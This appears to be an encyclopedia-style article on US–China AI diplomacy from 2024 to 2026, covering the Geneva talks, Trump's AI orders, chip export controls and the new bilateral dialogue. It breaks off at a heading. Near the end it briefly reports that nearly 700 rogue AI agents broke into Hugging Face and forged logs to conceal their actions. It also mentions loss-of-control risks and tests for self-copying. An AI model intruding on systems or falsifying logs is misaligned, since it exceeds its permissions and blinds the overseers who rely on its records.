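# US–China AI diplomacy under the second Trump administration

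## The Geneva talks and Washington's change of AI policy, 2024–2025

The United States and China held their first government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed in 2025 without a second meeting. In 2026 the two governments replaced them with a new dialogue, which the Treasury Department leads on the American side.

The two countries lead the world in AI and compete hard over it, but they share some of its dangers. A criminal or terrorist group could use a frontier model, one of the most capable available, against either country, regardless of where it was made. The Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* how one government could also mistake the other's AI malfunction for an attack and retaliate. US export controls, which require a government licence to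 sell advanced chips and the tools for making them to buyers in China, have made these dangers hard to discuss. Officials in Beijing see the controls as an effort to hold their country back. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nonetheless agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts from both sides should meet to discuss AI risk.

### Geneva, Beijing and Lima in 2024

On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

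The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own summary. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the US side had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but she named no particular misuse. The Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, recorded a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. It did not mention chips, but four people who were in the room told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegates treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

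American analysts tend to blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts and Beijing brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account. The official lists of participants only partly support this account. China also sent officials from its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, while Chhabra and Center held national security and diplomatic posts. The two sides' different aims probably mattered more. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" and tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

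Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing that August. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists AI safety among the subjects discussed but does not mention a second round. No second round took place in the nearly five months Biden had left in office, so the gap in the talks began before Donald Trump returned.

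The last result of the Biden period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed, in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets beside the American one, contains the same commitment but lacks a further American sentence on developing military AI prudently. The shared wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI in early warning or targeting. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*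 (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, nevertheless ranks the statement as the most significant advance in a process with modest results.

### What Biden's order had required

During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but he found the incoming officials "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not especially interested. Their first formal step, on domestic rules, removed much of what American officials might have brought to a second Geneva meeting.

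Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, about two weeks before the Woodside summit. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building or planning to build the most powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training runs and how they protected them, as well as who held a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how those weights were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, these included the results of any tests the company had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, manipulate events or copy itself.

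The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. These rules did not give the government power to block a model's release.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The rule would have covered Chinese developers who rented American computing power.

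### January 2025: repeal and replacement

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The revocation is one line among 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which deals mostly with diversity programmes, climate and immigration. CIO Dive later reported that the revocation ended the requirement to submit safety tests, which Trump considered overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

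The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. He also told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum within 45 days. The older national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which Biden's order had amended, remained in effect, as Trump informed Congress in March. A separate Biden order on building AI infrastructure stayed in force until 23 July 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, but in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its work on national security.

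Three days after the repeal Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which appears in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People often credit this second order with the revocation, but Order 14110 was already gone. The new order did three things:

- It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of prosperity, national security and "human flourishing".
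- It sent officials back through everything done under Biden's order, with instructions to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda to federal agencies.
- It gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan.

Trump did not replace the old reporting requirement, so American officials now depended on what companies chose to share. This mattered for diplomacy because officials cannot compare safety tests with another government without having the results. Neither January order mentioned China or closed the Geneva channel, but the administration did not use it.

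### Paris, February 2025

Vice President JD Vance first presented the new policy abroad on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international summits that Britain had begun in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that Vance told the audience the subject would be AI opportunity instead. His most widely repeated line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

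Two other passages got less notice. Vance conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military ends, and promised to "block such efforts full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He did not name China in that passage, but most listeners would have understood the reference. The speech thus treated AI in hostile hands as a real danger, but one to meet with American strength.

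The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, a general text in favour of AI that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy. China backed it, DW (2025) reported. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. Britain also declined to sign, but for a nearly opposite reason. Vance had warned in Paris against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Refusing to sign therefore did not prove indifference to risk. But the American refusal came on the same day as a speech that played down safety, and the declaration contained no binding rules.

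### Two plans in one week

On 23 July 2025 the administration published the AI Action Plan, the strategy that Order 14179 had called for. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. Under the first pillar, officials promised to "create a supportive environment for open models", meaning models whose weights anyone can download, and said such models had "geostrategic value" (both quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander). Chinese companies had built much of their foreign reach by releasing models of this kind.

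China appears mostly under the plan's third pillar, as a competitor. The administration pledged to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI standards and governance frameworks. It also wanted to enforce chip export controls more strictly and reduce gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, although its own licensing decisions went back and forth that year.

Much of the Biden-era concern with frontier risk remained in the same pillar. It assigned the renamed centre at the Commerce Department to evaluate the most capable models for national security dangers similar to those singled out in Biden's order, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This work now rested on agreements with developers instead of a legal duty to report.

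Three days later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government responded with an action plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan gave the United Nations a central place and emphasised sharing AI's benefits with developing countries. Neither position was new. In Geneva the Chinese delegation had already called for the UN to be the "main channel", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The proposed organisation gave that position an institution of its own, and Xiao notes that China had launched it in Shanghai by September 2026.

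The two plans list some of the same dangers but conflict on who should deal with them. Washington wanted its allies to adopt American technology and China to have less influence in international forums. Beijing wanted a broad forum in which the United States would be one member among many. Neither plan had an obvious place for a bilateral channel.

### Busan, and how to read the year

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), written by Chinese scholars, reports that the two sides listed AI among areas with good prospects for cooperation. That phrase could refer to commerce or medical research as well as safety, so it does not establish that the presidents discussed AI's dangers. The paper also confirms that the second round of the Geneva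 talks did not follow.

One reading of this record is that the administration objected to AI safety diplomacy as such. Sullivan's account of the transition, the tone of the Paris speech and comments by Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, all support this. As late as May 2026, Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

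On the rival reading, Washington objected only to multilateral rules. The Paris refusal, the AI Action Plan's passage on international bodies and a September 2025 speech at the UN Security Council all fit this reading. In the speech, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. The continued testing of frontier models also supports this reading, since officials who thought the risks imaginary would probably have ended it.

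The second reading explains the written policy better, but it doesn't explain the silence towards Beijing. Geneva had been a bilateral exchange of views that produced no rules or commitments. An administration that objected only to multilateral regulation could easily have kept that format. Most likely, officials gave it low priority. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Washington as "relatively lukewarm" about the talks in this period, which is weaker than opposed. The only meeting so far had gone badly, and Sullivan thought Chinese leaders were sincere about the dialogue but felt much less urgency about it than the Americans did.

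Later events also suggest that the administration gave AI talks with China low priority rather than opposing them on principle. In May 2026, within weeks of the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming skill at finding software flaws, the administration agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue with China on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported Beijing's confirmation on 19 May. Until then, negotiations between American and Chinese officials over AI had mainly been about chips.

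## Chip export controls as pressure and bargaining, 2025–2026

The chip controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped sales to China of any AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. Nvidia leads the world in designing such chips, and developers link thousands of them together to train a frontier model. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025) describes the purpose of the controls as maximising America's lead in AI by making it hard for Chinese firms to gather computing power on that scale. The Trump administration also began to treat the controls as something it could trade.

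### How a chip control works

A seller must first determine whether a chip is on the control list kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The main test is a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is processing. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes their speeds comparable.

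A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. For chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. A weaker chip can therefore need a licence if its performance density is high. Without this test, a manufacturer could avoid the licence requirement by replacing one large chip with several small ones.

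The exporter then applies to BIS, which consults other agencies. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh the particular sale. Commerce can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy instead of the list.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the H200, but only with a shortcut that skips some calculations with zeros. BIS counts performance without the shortcut, which is half as much. For the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* cites a TPP of 2,368 from the research firm Bernstein, equivalent to 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

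| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Calculation | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | About half |
| H200 | 989.5 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |

The H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by this measure. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says the H200 exceeds the limits almost tenfold, apparently because the paper uses the lower figure of 1,600. The H20 falls just below another cut-off in the rule, at 2,400. It also escapes the density test if its processor covers more than 740 square millimetres. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply.

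TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth is usually the main constraint on running a trained model, so a chip with a low TPP score can still run one well.

The controls also had two gaps that no threshold could close: chips could be smuggled into China, and Chinese companies could legally rent computing power abroad. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On renting, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A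 Chinese company could therefore train a model in Malaysia on a restricted chip that it could not buy for a data centre in Shanghai.

### Licences for sale, April to December 2025

The administration first tightened export controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, although the chip was still under the published thresholds. Nvidia told its investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

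In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from his last days in office to sort countries into three tiers for chip licences. According to the research firm Kharon, the bureau said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The decision was a concession to Nvidia and friendly governments rather than to Beijing, but it had the side effect of helping Chinese buyers. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and the announcement left some sellers unsure whether this requirement still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). By then, such subsidiaries had reportedly acquired hundreds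 of thousands of chips (Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026)).

In July 2025 the administration reversed its position on Nvidia's H20 chip and promised the company export licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the chip had been a bargaining counter in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Lutnick also argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he wanted the limit on chip exports to stay just ahead of what Chinese firms can make themselves.

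The following month Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its China sales of the chip, which Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, calls unprecedented. Trump presented the money as the country's return for his approval. The payment did not change who could use the chips or for what, so it weakened the claim that the April restriction had been about supercomputers.

In late September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, to stop them from buying through affiliates. Industry lobbyists complained to Axios that American firms would be "tied up chasing ownership records" (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, 2025). Beijing answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and after the Busan meeting each side suspended its measure for a year. The American suspension was due to end in November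 2026, but the two governments have since extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). If the extension covers everything agreed after Busan, the ownership rule is still on hold.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. He had just refused to allow sales of a version of Blackwell, the company's newest generation. McGuire writes that one motive was concern that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was becoming a serious rival to Nvidia. He thought this concern was mistaken because he estimated that Huawei would produce at most 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

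The US government again wanted payment, and Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* describes a 25% duty that officials collect when the Taiwan-made chips pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips take this route. The Congressional Research Service examined the legal basis for the duty in March 2026.

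BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, in force two days later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes easily, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's rival MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of 20,800.
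- Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, and may not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places.

BIS justified the change as necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. But it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting an H200 for use in China than in Malaysia. While BIS was relaxing controls on chip sales, Congress was working on bills to restrict chip rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments "sent mixed signals" about what Washington wanted.

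### Beijing declines to buy

Chinese regulators had already banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic products. McGuire judged the ban "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese firms were short of computing power. The Institute for Progress likewise expected Chinese firms to buy the H200 in large numbers if they could.

Early in 2026 Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had approved H200 imports, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Nvidia had yet to deliver any. Trump said the Chinese had not bought "because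 they chose not to". The Fudan paper attributes that choice to American conditions. The required payment looked to Beijing like a levy on China's own development, and the chips' required stop in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The paper also cites growing domestic supply. Chinese designs made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments within China in 2025.

Six months later little had changed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there was "a paucity of orders" as Chinese firms built their own. This is evidence against McGuire's interpretation. Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell, but a real preference for self-sufficiency now looks at least as likely. Relying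 on domestic chips limits China's computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

### The curbs of November 2026

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

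"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 758 H200s. That is a small cluster by the standards of frontier developers. McGuire put xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating in late 2025, at the equivalent of 275,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that BIS adds together sites networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

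The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Officials will review applications from data centres case by case, so how far the rule restricts Chinese firms will depend on how many licences they grant. BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

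BIS's stated reason was that Chinese companies were using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Domestic pressure had also been building. The House had passed a bill on remote access, and senators wanted a say over chip licences. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, then returned on 23 November. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

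The rule's authorship was more unusual than its content. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). By then the Treasury was also leading the AI talks with Beijing. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

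### Did chips belong to the AI talks?

Formally, the two governments handled chips separately from their talks on AI. The Commerce Department decides export licences under American law, and the two sides bargained over them in the economic and trade consultations led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. When Bessent announced in May 2026 that the two countries would discuss AI, he spoke of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists, and did not mention hardware. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were "not a major topic" at that month's summit. Trump gave reporters conflicting accounts, saying first that the H200 "didn't come up" and then that it did.

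In practice the two sets of talks are barely separate, because Bessent runs both for Washington. A Chinese official can complain to him about chips without waiting for a session on AI safety, and can also ask him to link the two issues. The Fudan scholars call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, so these Chinese experts, at least, have not accepted the separation.

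Bessent argues that the controls make talks possible. He said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails. Hardware estimates support his claim that the United States is ahead. The Institute for Progress estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales could cut the ratio to between 6.7 and 1.2. Chinese firms have bought few H200s, so Beijing's restraint, as well as Washington's, has preserved much of that lead.

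Despite the American lead in chips, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford figures that the Fudan scholars cite. The chip lead also does not explain when Beijing will talk. Washington was ahead in 2024 as well, with controls in force, and the Geneva meeting made no progress. The argument would matter more if the two governments were negotiating limits on their own models, because the side that is ahead can make concessions more easily. Neither side has to make such a concession to keep models from criminals.

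Critics of the controls reply that no government will be frank about AI dangers with a rival that is trying to hold it back. Beijing has grounds for seeing the policy that way, since one of the original American goals, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, was to "impair Chinese capabilities in AI and supercomputing". The Geneva talks, where the Chinese side turned quickly to chips, are the best evidence that resentment of the controls can crowd out discussion of safety.

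Later events do not fit the claim that controls make talks impossible. China agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026 with the controls still in place, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting on the day the new curbs took effect. Loosening the controls did not clearly earn goodwill either, since Beijing treated the H200 offer with suspicion. The controls may still prevent the deeper exchange that safety work eventually needs, such as sharing test results or details of how a model failed. Neither government has tried that yet, so the critics could still be right about it.

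Washington's reversals probably did more damage to AI diplomacy than the controls themselves. In 2025 the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on security grounds, allowed them again as part of a trade bargain, and then took a share of the proceeds. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that when Americans call something a security risk, the restriction may be negotiable. That would make it harder to convince the same officials of later American warnings about dangerous models.

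## How official talks returned, January to September 2026

Early in 2026, public calls for new government talks on AI came mainly from China. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes two. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Washington took up the idea in the spring, after an American company built a model that it decided not to release to the public.

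### Mythos and the change in Washington

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws. The company first gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their systems before attackers exploited such flaws. This scheme, Project Glasswing, later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

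Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that banks were among the companies that had to make urgent repairs, which may explain why the Treasury took such an interest. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and told the industry to prepare. In late April, a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent, cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, reported that the administration was already regularly monitoring for AI dangers, including catastrophic misuse and systems that escape control.

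MacCarthy and Schonander called the Mythos announcement the "turning point", but Bessent did not publicly give Mythos as the reason for talking to China. In a CNBC interview during the May summit, transcribed by Geopolitechs, he called the model a "step function jump" and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He then said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and he attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead.

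The timing supports them. The administration had left the Geneva channel unused for more than a year, and news of possible talks came a month after Anthropic's announcement. An American model would also give American officials a good reason to go to Beijing. Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon, and almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals would therefore depend partly on decisions made in China. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that by September Chinese firms had announced products they described as similar to Mythos.

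Other factors besides Mythos probably helped bring the talks back. The coming summit gave both governments a reason to look for agreements, and Chinese experts were taking extreme risks more seriously than the delegates in Geneva had. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which had tested models for such risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his company's.

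### What the unofficial talks contributed

Experts and former officials from both countries had kept meeting while the official channel was closed, in what diplomats call Track II talks. One group met in Beijing the week Trump and Xi met in Busan. The group discussed chips, AI and proposals for more communication between the governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

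A meeting in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025 came closer to the later official agenda. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) describes it in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 30 people took part, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. They worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to discuss how to manage them. They also compared what each side means by "loss of control" and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. This work is useful because two governments cannot alert each other to serious incidents unless they roughly agree on what is serious.

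Six months later, both problems from the Dubai exercises were on the list of possible topics for official talks. This is weak evidence of influence, since many people in both capitals had the same worries. Better evidence comes from one of Chen's anonymous sources, who said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. Washington thus seems to have used the unofficial channel to test its ideas, whether or not they began there.

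The idea of an incident alert was circulating before Washington proposed one. AI Safety in China records that two Chinese scholars, Xiao Qian of CISS and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, each called in May for ways to communicate about AI incidents.

Track II talks had fed into official ones before. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration had used them to float ideas for restoring military contacts before negotiating formally. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons "was only possible" because of years of such meetings. He took part in them, so he has an interest in their success. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who also takes part in Track II talks, was more modest, saying they can gain time and prepare the ground but need support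 from both governments to work.

### The Beijing summit

On 6 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks. Bessent was leading the US side. Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had been involved in setting up the channel, but Beijing had not yet named Bessent's counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* lists the possible topics as unexpected model behaviour, autonomous military systems and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the plan was for regular meetings.

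Senators were divided. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two leading AI powers needed to discuss "parameters". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they had talked about it and "that could be", but that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". He ended the answer by saying he wanted some. Bessent, who was much more definite, ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks.

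The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, and calls two new boards, for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said in reply to a reporter's question that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Beijing had now officially confirmed the dialogue, while the American side had only mentioned it in interviews.

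The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) treats this difference as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. Politics may also have mattered. Trump was telling television viewers that the United States was winning the AI race "by a lot", and a joint safety project with China would have fit poorly with that message.

### A slow summer

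The talks began 18 weeks after the summit, not four to eight. Meanwhile, the US government was still working out its own rules. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of their hacking abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this gave American officials something to bring to the talks. Ten days after the order, the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic withdrew Fable altogether until the government lifted the restriction on it.

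Relations between the two countries' AI industries also got worse. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its K3 model on Fable's output, a technique called distillation.

In July nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. They ran on OpenAI's models, and Chen describes them as rogue agents, not as the tools of a criminal group. The incident did not fit Bessent's description of the problem, because keeping models away from non-state actors would not prevent one like it. Around the end of August, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

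Reuters reported in July that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected little from a first meeting beyond agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

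Chen's report of 4 September gave the first details of the American agenda. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It also planned to complain about distillation. That would make the sharing harder to arrange, because American companies would be exchanging information with firms their government accused of stealing from them.

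Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the talks were important, and saw them as a major result for the leaders' summit. Singer told Chen that the officials were also concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The plans were still unsettled, and a Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

### New York, 20 September

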